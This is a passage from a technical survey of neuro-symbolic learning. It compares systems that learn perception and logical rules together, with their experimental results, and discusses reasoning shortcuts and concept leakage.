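A third option is to reduce the perception network's errors, but labelling concepts to train it takes work. *The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2024) introduces NeSyGPT, which starts from BLIP, a vision-language model that has already learned from large collections of images and text. NeSyGPT fine-tunes BLIP, or trains it a little further, on questions such as "which suit is this?" and "which rank is this?". If BLIP's answer is not on the list of valid answers, NeSyGPT substitutes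 the valid answer with the most similar spelling. ILASP or FastLAS then learns rules from the answers.

Given one labelled image of each of the 52 cards in Follow Suit, BLIP read over 98% of new card images correctly. ILASP then learned the correct rules from 10 labelled tricks in all five runs. This held with four players and with ten, and with the deck whose cards the ordinary network had misread in the FFNSL tests. BLIP was given labelled examples from that deck this time, so the result does not show that it would read an unfamiliar deck accurately.

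Fine-tuning was essential, since BLIP identified only 7% of the standard cards without it. GPT-4 Vision, a more advanced model that the researchers tried in December 2023, identified 90% without fine-tuning, but ILASP still did not learn the correct rules from 100 tricks. If errors are independent, 90% accuracy per card means that all four cards are right in about two thirds of tricks. FFNSL had learned good rules from worse data, so accuracy per card cannot fully explain the failure. Because the experiment dates from 2023, it provides little evidence about what current models can do without fine-tuning.

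In another task, NeSyGPT learned to add two handwritten digits. The table shows how it did with 50 labelled sums and different numbers of labelled digits:

| Labelled digits | Digits read correctly | Runs with the correct rule | Sums correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72% | 5 of 5 | 53% |
| 20 | 79% | 5 of 5 | 63% |
| 100 | 92% | 5 of 5 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 5 of 5 | 95% |

FastLAS had already learned the correct rule in the first row, yet the system got almost half of the sums wrong. The last column is close to the square of the second, as we would expect if a sum is right only when both digits are read correctly. The system could improve only by reading the digits better, since more labelled sums would not have improved the rule.

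### Right answers from wrong readings

Other tasks tolerate more perception errors. In one, photographs of leaves represent the crops in up to five fields, and the question is whether one or two diseases can be chosen so that every field has at least one of them. Without fine-tuning, BLIP correctly identified fewer than one leaf in a thousand, but NeSyGPT still answered 77% of the questions correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. Some questions can be answered without identifying the diseases correctly. For example, if there are only two fields and each has a diseased crop, the answer is always yes.

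This effect also matters for CLEVR-Hans3, a dataset that Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting built in 2021. Its computer-generated images contain up to ten simple objects, each with a size, colour, material and shape. There are three classes:

- Class 1 has a large cube and a large cylinder.
- Class 2 has a small metal cube and a small sphere.
- Class 3 has a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere.

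The dataset contains planted confounds, which are features that are correlated with a class in the training images but not in the test images. In class 1, for example, the large cube is always grey during training. A classifier that relies on the grey colour will do well in training but fail on the test. A learner that favours short rules is partly protected, because if "large cube and large cylinder" already fits the training images, adding "grey" makes the rule longer without excluding any more images.

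Cunnington and colleagues compared NeSyGPT with αILP, a system from 2023 that learns rules by adjusting numerical weights. Both learned the rules from 250 labelled images:

| Images used to train perception | αILP | NeSyGPT | Test images in which NeSyGPT read every object correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 0.951 | 0.985 | 93% |
| 9,000 | 0.499 | 0.863 | 41% |

With 500 labelled images, αILP improved to 0.975 in the first row, while NeSyGPT stayed at 0.985. The 70,000 images in one row come from the original CLEVR dataset, which lacks the planted confounds, while the 9,000 in the other are the CLEVR-Hans3 training images. A perception network trained on the smaller set could learn to associate large cubes with grey, which may explain some of its errors.

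NeSyGPT classified 86% of the images correctly, though it read every object correctly in only 41%. These results are compatible because the classes depend on only a few of the readings. An image with ten objects requires 40 readings, four for each object. If each reading is right 97.8% of the time and errors are independent, all 40 are right in 41% of images. Class 1 depends on four readings, class 2 on five and class 3 on six, so at the same accuracy, all the relevant readings are right in 87% to 91% of images. These figures are illustrative, since many images have fewer than ten objects.

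The rules were also imperfect with 9,000 perception images, averaging 0.831 accuracy, but reached 1.0 with 70,000. This probably measures how well the rules classify images when given the true facts. If so, the rules did slightly better with the network's readings than with the true facts, perhaps because the learner had adapted them to the network's usual mistakes. Correcting the network could then make the system worse until the rules were relearned.

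The 86% accuracy also applies only to these three classes. If a user edited a rule to mention a brown cylinder, the result would depend on readings that the original test hardly checked. If the system described the whole scene to justify its answer, the description would contain a mistake in 59% of images.

### Letting a person correct the rule

People can notice some errors more easily than a learner can infer them. *Rapid Image Labeling via Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents Rapid, a system based on this idea. Rapid first learns one rule per class from three labelled images, then selects three more images in each round for a user to check. It chooses images that differ from each other, favouring those that satisfy the rules of several classes at once. The user can correct the labels and edit the rules. In tests, Rapid reached its best accuracy on each task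 within 13 rounds, with at most 39 labelled images.

| Task | Rapid | Rapid without rule edits | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing glaucoma | 85% | 85% | 74% |
| Identifying bird species | 86% | 67% | 74% |
| Recognising occupations | 88% | 82% | 98% |
| Recognising traffic scenes | 83% | 74% | 93% |

The neural networks learned from 60 images for glaucoma and 90 for the other tasks. They outperformed Rapid on occupations and traffic scenes, probably because they had already trained on many similar photographs. Rapid did better on the two specialist tasks, but without the edits it did worse than the best network on birds.

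A script took the place of doctors and birdwatchers in these tests. In each round, it copied one correct clause into Rapid's rules from a set of good rules the researchers had written in advance. When the script made these edits but corrected no labels, Rapid reached the same final accuracy on all four tasks. The experiment therefore shows how much correct edits can help, but not whether people would make them. For glaucoma, where Rapid could learn a good rule by itself, the edits mainly saved time, reducing the rounds it needed from 21 to four.

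Rapid is also vulnerable to mistakes in the data. Its learner adds clauses until the rule covers every positive example and no negative one, with no penalty for length. Wang and colleagues warn that one wrong label can produce a rule that makes no sense, and a wrong symbol can do the same. The final rule for the orange-crowned warbler has 15 alternative clauses, and a bird needs to satisfy only one. One clause requires only a red breast, which orange-crowned warblers do not have.

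The glaucoma rule is much simpler. It diagnoses glaucoma if the area of the optic cup, a hollow where the optic nerve leaves the eye, is more than 0.31 times the area of the disc around it. A doctor can easily change this threshold, but if the perception network draws the cup too large in one patient's image, changing the rule won't correct the measurement. A threshold that gives this patient the right diagnosis may give others the wrong one.

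## Can concepts and rules be learned together, without labels for the concepts?

All the pipelines described so far needed concept labels. Someone had to show the network which images were sevens or kings before the rule learner could start, and even NeSyGPT needed one labelled image of each card. Labelling only the final answer is often easier. A passenger can mark photographs of spots as good or not good without marking every door and sidewalk in them. But if these marks are the only labels, the network needs a rule to determine what it should recognise, and the learner needs the network's symbols to find that rule.

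*Abductive Knowledge Induction From Raw Data* (Dai and Muggleton, 2020) gives an example with three images of handwritten digits and the label 6. If the network reads the digits as 1, 2 and 3, the rule could be "add the digits" or "multiply the digits". If a poorly trained network reads them as 2, 2 and 3, neither rule fits, but "multiply the last two digits" does. Training the network to agree with this rule would reinforce the wrong reading.

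They write the task as a search for the rules H and the network weights θ that maximise:

the product, over all examples, of the sum over readings z of P(label, z | images, H, θ)

A reading assigns one concept value to each image, such as "1, 2, 3" for three images. The formula sums over readings because the correct one is unknown. Small adjustments can improve the network's weights θ but not the rules H, since no rule lies halfway between adding and multiplying. Some systems therefore alternate between training a network and running a symbolic learner. Others represent the rules as numerical weights too, so that the same training process can adjust both.

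### Alternating between the network and the rule learner

Dai and Muggleton's system, Meta_Abd, proposes a rule and then reasons backwards from the label to the readings that would produce it, a step called abduction. Suppose the proposed rule is addition, the label is 6, and the network is confident that the first two digits are 2 and 3. The third digit must then be 1, however unclear the image is. Meta_Abd scores each combination of a rule and a reading:

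score(H, z) = 6 / (π × size of H)² × the network's probability for z

A rule twice as long gets the same score only if its reading is four times as probable. Meta_Abd keeps the combination of rule and reading with the highest score and trains the network as if that reading were correct.

Early in training, the network gives similar probabilities to many readings, so the one that Meta_Abd keeps is often wrong. NSIL (Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Learner), which Cunnington and colleagues present in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data*, avoids this choice by training on all the readings that fit. It works as follows:

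1. The symbolic learner finds the shortest rules that can produce every label in the training data. The network starts with random weights.
2. For each example, an answer set program lists every reading that gives the label under the current rules. NSIL trains the network to raise the total probability of these readings.
3. NSIL updates the examples it gives to the symbolic learner, which then learns new rules.
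4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat a fixed number of times.

Suppose the current rule is addition and two images have the label 3. With invented probabilities for an early network, step 2 could look like this:

| Reading | First image | Second image | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 + 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 2 + 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 3 + 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The total is 0.26, and training raises it. The reading 2 + 1 supplies 77% of the total, so it influences the update most, but the other readings also contribute. If the images actually show 1 and 2, later examples can correct the network. For instance, a pair labelled 0 must be two zeros, and a pair labelled 18 must be two nines. Once the network recognises zeros, it can learn to recognise ones from pairs labelled 1, and then other digits in the same way.

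### How NSIL revises a wrong rule

This training works only if the rule is right. To correct a wrong rule, NSIL gives the symbolic learner pairs of "corrective examples". If the reading is "1, 2" and the label is 3, one example requires the reading to give 3 and the other requires it not to. Each example's weight is its penalty in the learner's score. *Inductive Learning of Complex Knowledge from Raw Data*, an earlier NSIL paper by Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2022), calls the paired examples "exploit" and "explore" examples, because one favours keeping the current rule and the other favours changing it.

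The weights depend on two measurements. The false-negative rate is the percentage of examples with a given label that the whole system gets wrong. The confidence is the network's average probability for a reading, as a percentage, over the examples with that label where it predicts that reading. For a reading that gives the label under the current rules:

weight for = confidence

weight against = false-negative rate ÷ number of readings that give the label − confidence

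NSIL keeps both weights between 0 and 100. In one of Cunnington and colleagues' examples, a wrong rule gives the label 3 for three readings, and the system misses 95% of the examples labelled 3. On those examples, the network always predicts "1, 2", with 75% confidence. The weights are then:

| Reading | Weight for giving 3 | Weight against giving 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 75 | 0 |
| 0, 4 | 0 | 31.67 |
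| 2, 3 | 0 | 31.67 |

The next rule should therefore still give 3 for "1, 2" but something else for the other two readings. If the rule were correct, the false-negative rate 5% and the confidence 98%, all four readings that sum to 3 would have a weight of 98 for and 0 against, which would strongly favor keeping the rule.

The network's confidence was important. When Cunnington and colleagues ignored it and used only the false-negative rate, NSIL still found the correct rules in an arithmetic task, at the seventh iteration, but in a task with only two possible labels its rules kept alternating. A high error rate on one of two labels casts doubt on many readings at once, so it doesn't indicate which ones to change.

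### What NSIL learned

Cunnington and colleagues repeated two of Dai and Muggleton's tasks, in which the label is the sum or product of a sequence of digits. NSIL and Meta_Abd learned from 3,000 sequences of two to five images. The table shows the results for sums, along with Dai and Muggleton's result for an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences:

| System | Digits read correctly | Average error on sums of 100 digits |
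|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 9.8% | 449.8 |
| Meta_Abd | 95.3% | 6.6 |
| NSIL | 98.4% | 4.0 |

A hundred random digits add up to 450 on average, so the LSTM's error was about as large as the sum. NSIL learned a recursive rule that works for any length, and its remaining error came from misread digits. For products, the digit accuracies were closer, at 98.3% for NSIL and 97.7% for Meta_Abd.

A second task, E9P, uses two digits. If the first is even, the label is the second digit, and otherwise it is 9 plus the second digit. NSIL learned one rule for each case, with "even" as a condition in the first and "not even" in the second. Cunnington and colleagues had supplied the predicates even and plus_nine, so NSIL only had to find the right combination. With 1,200 training pairs, its network classified 96.2% of digits correctly in E9P, but only 89.1% when the label was the sum. The E9P labels are more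 informative. Under the correct rule, a label of 4 means the second digit is 4, and a label of 12 means it is 3. Only a label of 9 leaves the second digit uncertain. When the label is the sum, a 12 could come from any of seven ordered pairs of digits.

The hardest task uses only yes-or-no labels. The input is a collection of sets whose elements are images of the digits 1 to 5, and the task is to decide whether the collection has a "hitting set" of at most two elements. A hitting set shares at least one element with every set in the collection. For {1}, {1, 3} and {4}, the answer is yes, because {1, 4} shares an element with each of them. From 1,502 examples, NSIL learned a program with a choice rule and constraints, and answered 99.6% of the test questions correctly. The program can also list the hitting sets, which were not included in the labels. Meta_Abd cannot learn such a program because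 it does not support `not`, choices or constraints. When images of clothing replaced the digits, NSIL's accuracy fell to 87.5%.

These results were close to those of systems given more information. On hitting sets of digits, a network trained with the correct rules reached 99.8%, and a pipeline whose network was trained on labelled digits reached 99.4%. The missing labels mattered more when data was scarce. With 1,200 pairs in the addition task, NSIL got 87.8% of sums right, compared with about 91.5% for each of the other two systems.

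Symbolic search also slows NSIL down, because it runs the learner again at every iteration. For E9P, NSIL found the correct rules in about eight minutes with the original predicates. With 11 more predicates, including subtraction and plus_one to plus_eight, it needed 16 hours.

### Replacing the choice of rules with weights

The other family of systems builds on an older system, ∂ILP, introduced in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017). ∂ILP generates a large set of candidate rules from templates. It gives each rule a weight that can take intermediate values, so a rule can be partly selected rather than only included or excluded. It then applies the rules to the facts repeatedly, using the weights to give each conclusion a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error between these values and the labels, as in an ordinary neural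 network.

This method tolerates wrong labels because each one shifts the weights only a little. ∂ILP still performed reasonably well when up to 20% of the training labels were wrong. But every candidate rule takes up memory, which limited the system to predicates with at most two arguments. ∂ILP also did not solve the circular problem, because Evans and Grefenstette trained the image network on labelled digits beforehand.

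Later systems removed the templates. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021) describes one called dNL-ILP, which learns directly which predicates belong in a rule. *ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) also uses no templates, and reports more accurate and stable rules than earlier differentiable systems when some labels are wrong. Its experiments used symbolic and probabilistic facts, not images.

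*pix2rule* does train the image network and the rules together. Cingillioglu and Russo (2021), in *pix2rule*, make an ordinary network layer behave like "and" or "or" by fixing one of its terms. True is 1 and false is −1, and the output for inputs x with weights w is:

y = tanh(sum of w × x + β), where β = δ × (largest |w| − sum of all |w|)

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The layer acts as "and" when δ is 1 and as "or" when δ is −1. In the drop-off rule, on_sidewalk and near_door could have weights of 6, blocked a weight of −6, and an irrelevant predicate a weight of 0. For "and", β is 6 − 18 = −12. Spot a meets all three conditions, so its total is 18 − 12 = 6, and tanh turns this into almost 1. Spot b fails one condition, so its total is 6 − 12 = −6, and the output is almost −1. During training, δ moves gradually from near 0 to its final value, because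 a strict "and" with many inputs gives the network below it little signal to learn from.

An "and" layer followed by an "or" layer can represent several alternative rules. Cingillioglu and Russo first tested this design on symbolic data, where the task was to learn which patterns of connections in a graph made its label true. The rules averaged about seven conditions in the easy version and 51 in the hard one. *pix2rule* learned both in just over two minutes, with at least 99% accuracy. FastLAS solved the easy version in 30 seconds but had not finished the medium one, with about 37 conditions, after 16 hours.

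### What is lost when weights become rules

A trained layer's weights can have any value, so the layer still has to be turned into a rule. *pix2rule* sets a weight to zero if accuracy barely changes without it, changes the remaining large weights to 6 or −6, and then removes any that have become unnecessary. On the graph task, this lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. On the easy version with 15% of the training facts wrong, it raised accuracy from 89% to 100%, probably because it removed weights that had fitted the noise.

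On images, the conversion often destroyed what the network had learned. In the tests below, the network had to identify relations between coloured shapes, such as whether two were the same. The test images used shapes absent from the training data, and guessing would be right about half the time.

| Task | Training images | Accuracy before conversion | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
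| Between | 1,000 | 100% | 97% |
| Occurs | 1,000 | 99% | 79% |
| All four tasks together | 1,000 | 99% | 55% |
| All four tasks together | 5,000 | 99% | 92% |
| XOccurs | 5,000 | 96% | 51% |

These are median results, and some individual runs did better. In general, the rules reliably beat guessing only when the network was at least 99% accurate before conversion. A system can therefore reach 96% accuracy without containing any usable rule, so someone who wants to rely on the rule needs to know how accurate the rule itself is.

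The rules were also hard to read. One rule for "between" has eight conditions, such as binary(Y,Z,6), where the 6 identifies a relation the network learned without a label. Cingillioglu and Russo removed conditions one at a time and found that binary(X,Y,6) mattered most, but they could not connect it to shape, colour or position.

*Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) solves the conversion problem by changing the arithmetic. In its language, square brackets mark a choice the system has to learn. "On the sidewalk and [near a door, shaded]" stands for two possible rules, one for each option. Each option has a weight, and exactly one weight is above 0.5. The system evaluates the choice as "(weight 1 and near a door) or (weight 2 and shaded)".

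Suppose the weights are 0.6 for the door and 0.4 for shade, and the network outputs 0.7 for a door and 0 for shade. Many systems multiply numbers joined by "and", which here gives 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. This is below 0.5, so the choice counts as false. The extracted rule depends only on whether there is a door, and 0.7 rounds to true, so the rule gives the opposite answer.

Bizzaro and Daniele instead use Gödel logic, which takes the smaller number for "and" and the larger for "or". The result is then 0.6, which agrees with the extracted rule. The smaller or larger of two numbers is always one of the two, so rounding before or after gives the same answer. For "not", the system subtracts from 1, which also preserves the agreement. The extracted rule therefore gives the same yes-or-no answers as the trained system, provided it receives the same network outputs, rounded.

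Gödel logic is harder to train because the process can get stuck on a poor choice. *Logic of Hypotheses* therefore adds random noise to the weights during training, a method from *Gradient-Based Optimization on Gödel Logic as Discrete Local Search* (2025). That paper tested the method on 9×9 Sudoku grids of handwritten digits, with the rules of Sudoku already provided. Accuracy was 63% with noise and 61% without, and the version with noise ran faster. Very large combinatorial problems may need better search methods, according to the same paper.

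Bizzaro and Daniele tested the whole approach on a visual version of noughts and crosses. Handwritten zeros stood for X, ones for O and twos for blank squares, and the only label was whether X had won. Their best version scored 0.97 out of 1 on images. Its extracted formulas averaged 0.99, presumably because they were evaluated on the true boards, without misread digits. In four of 30 runs, the formula was exactly right, listing the eight possible winning lines. A rival system, DLN, scored 0.96 on images but only 0.37 after conversion to formulas.

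However, lossless conversion does not guarantee a better rule. On 12 ordinary data tables, *Logic of Hypotheses* scored 0.85 on average. The rules extracted from MLLP, a system that multiplies, averaged 0.84, down from 0.87 before conversion. But on a table of letters with 26 classes, MLLP's rules scored 0.80 even after losing accuracy in conversion, compared with 0.77 for *Logic of Hypotheses*.

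The brackets also let people supply part of a rule. In a simulated task about wildfire risk, Bizzaro and Daniele gave the system 15 candidate rules, three of them correct. The image network had to learn to recognise forests and dry vegetation from the final risk label alone. The system did better when it was given more of the rule in advance, and it outperformed a modified version of ∂ILP whenever part of the rule was missing.

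### Grouping images before finding rules

γILP, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses the similarity between images as an additional source of information. A pretrained network first converts each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar images usually have similar embeddings. γILP sorts the embeddings into clusters and replaces each image with the centre of its cluster. Different handwritten threes can then count as the same thing, although the system has no name for it.

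To find rules, γILP repeatedly fills variables such as X, Y and Z with images. It then checks whether each possible condition is among the known facts about the images' clusters. One such condition is succ(X,Y), which means that Y comes directly after X. These checks produce a row of zeros and ones. Each row's label is 1 if the images filling the head of the rule come from a positive example, and 0 if γILP has replaced one of them at random. A small network learns to predict the label from the row.

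In its simplest form, each unit in this network represents one rule. The unit's weights add up to 1, and its output is:

the larger of 0 and (sum of weights × conditions − d) ÷ (1 − d)

With d = 0.5 and a weight of 0.5 on each of two conditions, the output is (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 1 if both hold and 0 if only one holds, so the unit acts as "and". After training, γILP forms each rule from the conditions whose weights are above a threshold. It trains the clusters and the rules together, so errors in the rules can also change how it groups the images.

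Gao and colleagues tested γILP on six number tasks in which images of digits replaced the numbers. It learned complete rules for predecessor, odd, even and less-than, but failed on Fizz and Buzz, the tasks of identifying multiples of three and five. The correct rules for Fizz and Buzz need at least four and six variables respectively, more than γILP could handle within the time limit. The number of possible conditions in these two tasks grows from 11 with three variables to 41 with six. GPT-5, a general-purpose language model from 2025, found complete rules for all six tasks, even though random strings replaced the names of the relations.

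The relations themselves were not hidden. γILP received facts stating that one image was the successor of another, and it only lacked the digits' names. The other main test, on Kandinsky patterns, provided no relations. These images contain simple shapes in red, blue and yellow, and the system learned from 30 labelled images per task. The table gives the best accuracy of ten runs on 30 test images:

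| Method | At least one red shape | At least one triangle | Two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| γILP | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| RIPPER, an older rule learner, on the same kind of clusters | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Image network alone | 80% | 90% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 38% | 78% | 67% |

In "two pairs", the image must contain two separate pairs of matching shapes, one pair with the same colour and the other with different colours. γILP's rule only required two objects of the same shape and different colours, so it missed half of the definition. The 75% is also not far above chance, because the best of ten runs of random guessing on 30 images would average about 64%. RIPPER's results suggest that success on the two easy tasks came mostly from the clustering. Once every red shape is in an all-red cluster, a rule learner only has to list those clusters.

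### What people still have to supply

None of these systems starts from pixels and labels alone:

| System | Learns perception and rules together | Rules it can learn | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta_Abd | yes | recursive, without `not` | concept values, basic predicates, rule templates |
| NSIL | yes | whatever ILASP or FastLAS can learn | concept values, basic predicates, limits on the search |
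| ∂ILP | no | recursive, without `not`, at most two arguments per predicate | a trained image network, rule templates |
| *pix2rule* | yes | with `not`, and recursive in one version | maximum numbers of variables, relations and rules |
| *Logic of Hypotheses* | yes | combinations of fixed yes-or-no statements | number of concepts per image, structure of the formula |
| γILP | partly | without `not`, up to about three variables | a pretrained image network, number of clusters, sometimes the relations |

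NSIL can learn the widest range of rules because it uses full symbolic learners, but adding predicates quickly slows it down. The number of possible readings also grows quickly, from 100 for two digits to 100,000 for five. *pix2rule* handles long rules much better, but it has to check every way of assigning objects to variables, so it first selects a few objects from each image. *Logic of Hypotheses* has no variables, so it avoids this checking. Without variables, however, it cannot express "some object Y is a door", and its formula for noughts and crosses has a separate statement for each square.

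Most of these tests also used simplified images. NSIL received each digit as a separate image, and Gao and colleagues cut the Kandinsky shapes out of a plain grey background. The objects in a street photograph are not already separated. NSIL was also given the number of digits, ten, and γILP used ten clusters to match, but nobody can say in advance how many kinds of object matter to a passenger choosing a drop-off spot. The labels "good" and "not good" also give far less information about each image than the sum of two digits does, so many different sets of concepts could explain the same labels.

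## Do the words in a learned rule mean what they say?

Suppose a system learns the drop-off rule only from photographs marked "good" or "not good". An engineer has named one of the perception network's outputs near_door, but none of the training images have labels showing where the doors are. Training adjusts that output only to get the final answers right, so the output may come to detect something else, such as a lit shop window. When the final answers are correct but the concepts don't have their intended meaning, the system has learned a reasoning shortcut.

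### A proof with two concepts

Let a and b be the true values of two concepts, each 1 or 0. The label is "yes" if exactly one of them is 1, that is, if a and b differ. Suppose the network inverts both concepts and outputs 1 − a and 1 − b. These outputs differ exactly when a and b differ, so the rule gives the right label for every image even though the network gets both concepts wrong. More images would not help, because the inverted network and the correct one always lead to the same label.

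Marconato and colleagues count all the shortcuts in this task. The combinations (0, 0) and (1, 1) have one label, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the other. For each true combination, the network can output either combination with the same label. That makes 2⁴ = 16 ways to get every label right, of which 15 are shortcuts. If the same network has to read each input separately, inversion is the only shortcut left.

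The count grows quickly when many combinations share a label. In the driving example, the car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, so three of the four combinations mean "stop". For each of these, the network can report any of the three and still predict "stop". This gives 3³ = 27 ways to predict every stop correctly, 26 of which are shortcuts. One shortcut is to report a red light and no pedestrian whenever a pedestrian is in the road, which makes the car stop but gives a false reason. This becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance would mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on.

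*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes another kind of shortcut, in which a network can satisfy a constraint of the form "if P, then Q" by never reporting P. For example, a network that never detects a pedestrian satisfies "if there is a pedestrian, brake" for every image.

### When the system learns the rule too

A fixed rule at least limits what the concepts can be. If the system also learns the rule, it can change both together. Take a network that reads every handwritten digit d as 9 − d. With the rule "18 minus the sum of the two readings", it adds every pair correctly. The same is possible for any of the 10! = 3,628,800 ways to assign ten names to ten digits, if the rule is rewritten to match. (For most of them the rewritten rule would be a long table, so a system such as NSIL, which starts with addition and prefers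 short rules, is unlikely to choose them.)

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) does not count such renamings as shortcuts. It accepts a solution if each learned concept corresponds to exactly one true concept, each of its values corresponds to exactly one true value, and the rule changes to match. A person can repair a renaming by looking at a few images, noticing that "7" always means 2, and changing the name everywhere. A person can name γILP's unnamed clusters the same way if each contains only one kind of thing.

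Relabelling cannot separate concepts that the network has merged. Suppose the label says only whether the sum of two digits is odd. The network can then fit the labels with just two outputs, 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Renaming the 0 output won't show whether the image was a 2 or an 8. Renaming also fails when an output mixes parts of different concepts. If one output is true for doors in sunlight and for benches in shade, neither "door" nor "bench" is the right name.

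A network can also learn a wrong rule along with a merged concept. In one of Bortolotti and colleagues' examples, the training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even, but never even–odd. The network maps even digits to 0 and odd digits to 1, and the learned rule subtracts the second value from the first. This gives the correct labels for the training pairs (0, 0 and 1), but it gives −1 for an even–odd pair, which is not a valid label.

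Their formula for counting these joint shortcuts shows how many more shortcuts are possible when the rule is learned too. With only the digits 0 to 3, and a network that reads each digit separately, the odd-or-even task has 31 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and 55,296 when the system can learn any table that assigns a label to each pair of readings. In most of the 55,296, the network merges the four digits into two readings. These use only four of the table's 16 entries, so the other 12 can contain anything.

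### When are shortcuts possible?

Marconato and colleagues state the condition for a fixed rule as follows. Let g be a combination of true concept values, α(g) the combination that the network reports, and β the rule that turns concepts into a label. The network gets every training label right if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

The number of shortcuts is the number of learnable mappings α that satisfy this equation, minus one for the correct mapping. The formula covers networks that always output the same combination for the same true concepts. Other networks can switch between several shortcuts.

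The number of shortcuts depends partly on the rule. If the label were 2a + b, each of the four combinations would have its own label and there would be no shortcuts. The number also depends on the data. Suppose a system learns to add from two examples, an image of 4 and 5 labelled 9 and an image of 3 and 2 labelled 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Two more examples, 5 and 5 labelled 10 and 5 and 3 labelled 8, rule out every wrong reading. The first fixes the reading of 5, which fixes 4 and 3, and 3 then fixes 2.

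If the count is zero, any system that fits the labels perfectly on unlimited data has the right concepts. This theorem also assumes that the system cannot become more confident in a label by splitting weight among concept combinations with different labels. Systems that calculate with probabilities, as in the driving example, meet this condition.

A second theorem uses the number of concept combinations that each label excludes, averaged over the labels in the data. If this average is below its maximum and nothing restricts the network, some network gets every label right but is arbitrarily wrong about the concepts. The average reaches its maximum only when every label leaves a single possible combination. "Go" excludes three of the four combinations and "stop" excludes one, so with equal numbers of "go" and "stop" images the average is 2, below the maximum of 3.

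Restricting the network can make a task safe even below this maximum. Suppose one network reads each of k inputs separately. For the task to be safe, the label must determine the inputs' value whenever they all have the same one. Addition meets this condition, because two zeros give 0, two ones give 2, and so on. "Exactly one of A and B" fails, because two zeros and two ones both give "no". For rules that meet the condition, the concept error shrinks only in proportion to the k-th root of the label error, and the number of training examples needed can grow steeply with k.

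MNIST Addition is therefore one of the safe tasks, as long as the training data contain enough different pairs. NSIL and several other systems learned good concepts on that task, but this is little evidence that they would do so on a task with yes-or-no labels.

Two tools can check a task for shortcuts before anyone trains a network. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces rsbench, a set of test tasks that comes with a tool for estimating the number of shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) presents an answer set program that checks whether there are any, and examines how much computation it takes to answer that question. Both tools need the correct rule and a complete list of concepts, which nobody has for a passenger's private preference.

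### How often do networks learn them?

The existence of a shortcut does not mean that training will find it. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this in 2025 on MNIST Addition, on the odd-or-even task, and on computer-generated scenes of two to four objects with the same three class definitions as CLEVR-Hans3. Before scoring the concepts, they matched each learned value to the true value it fitted best, so a harmless renaming cost nothing. The scores are F1, where 1 is perfect:

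| Task | System | Rule | Labels | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | DeepProbLog | given | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Addition | Concept bottleneck | learned | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Odd or even | DeepProbLog | given | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Odd or even | Concept bottleneck | learned | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Odd or even | Deep Symbolic Learning | learned | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Scenes | DeepProbLog | given | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Scenes | Concept bottleneck | learned | 0.99 | 0.19 |

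None of these systems had concept labels, but on the safe task they still learned the right digits. On the other two tasks, no tested system scored above 0.5 on concepts, not even DeepProbLog, which had the correct rule from the start. Many of the networks had merged concepts, which the odd-or-even task allows.

They then trained the concept bottleneck without any even–odd pairs. It scored 0.99 on the kinds of pair it had seen and 0.01 on even–odd pairs. Labelling every digit in the training images raised the even–odd score only to 0.40, because the system can identify digits correctly and still learn subtraction. The score reached 0.97 only when they also trained the rule component directly on true digits and their labels.

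These results show that ordinary training readily finds shortcuts in tasks that have them. They do not show how common shortcuts are in practical applications, because the researchers chose two of the three tasks for having shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues say the real-world frequency is hard to estimate.

### Extra information in the scores

A concept can also be accurate and still misleading. Suppose a passenger avoids shade, but the vocabulary has no predicate for shade. The network gives near_door a score of 0.99 at sunny spots by a door and 0.91 at shaded ones. Both scores round to "true", so near_door is right every time. But the weighted sum 100 × near_door − 95 gives 4 for the sunny spots and −4 for the shaded ones, so the rule can use near_door to detect shade. Someone reading the weights would wrongly conclude that the passenger cares a great deal about doors.

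This is called concept leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task with mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another. If C is the true concept, Ĉ the network's score for it and Y the label, there is leakage when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y).

In the example, the score for near_door gives more information about the passenger's choice than the presence of a door does. A score can also leak information about other concepts. For example, the score for an object's shape can contain information about its colour.

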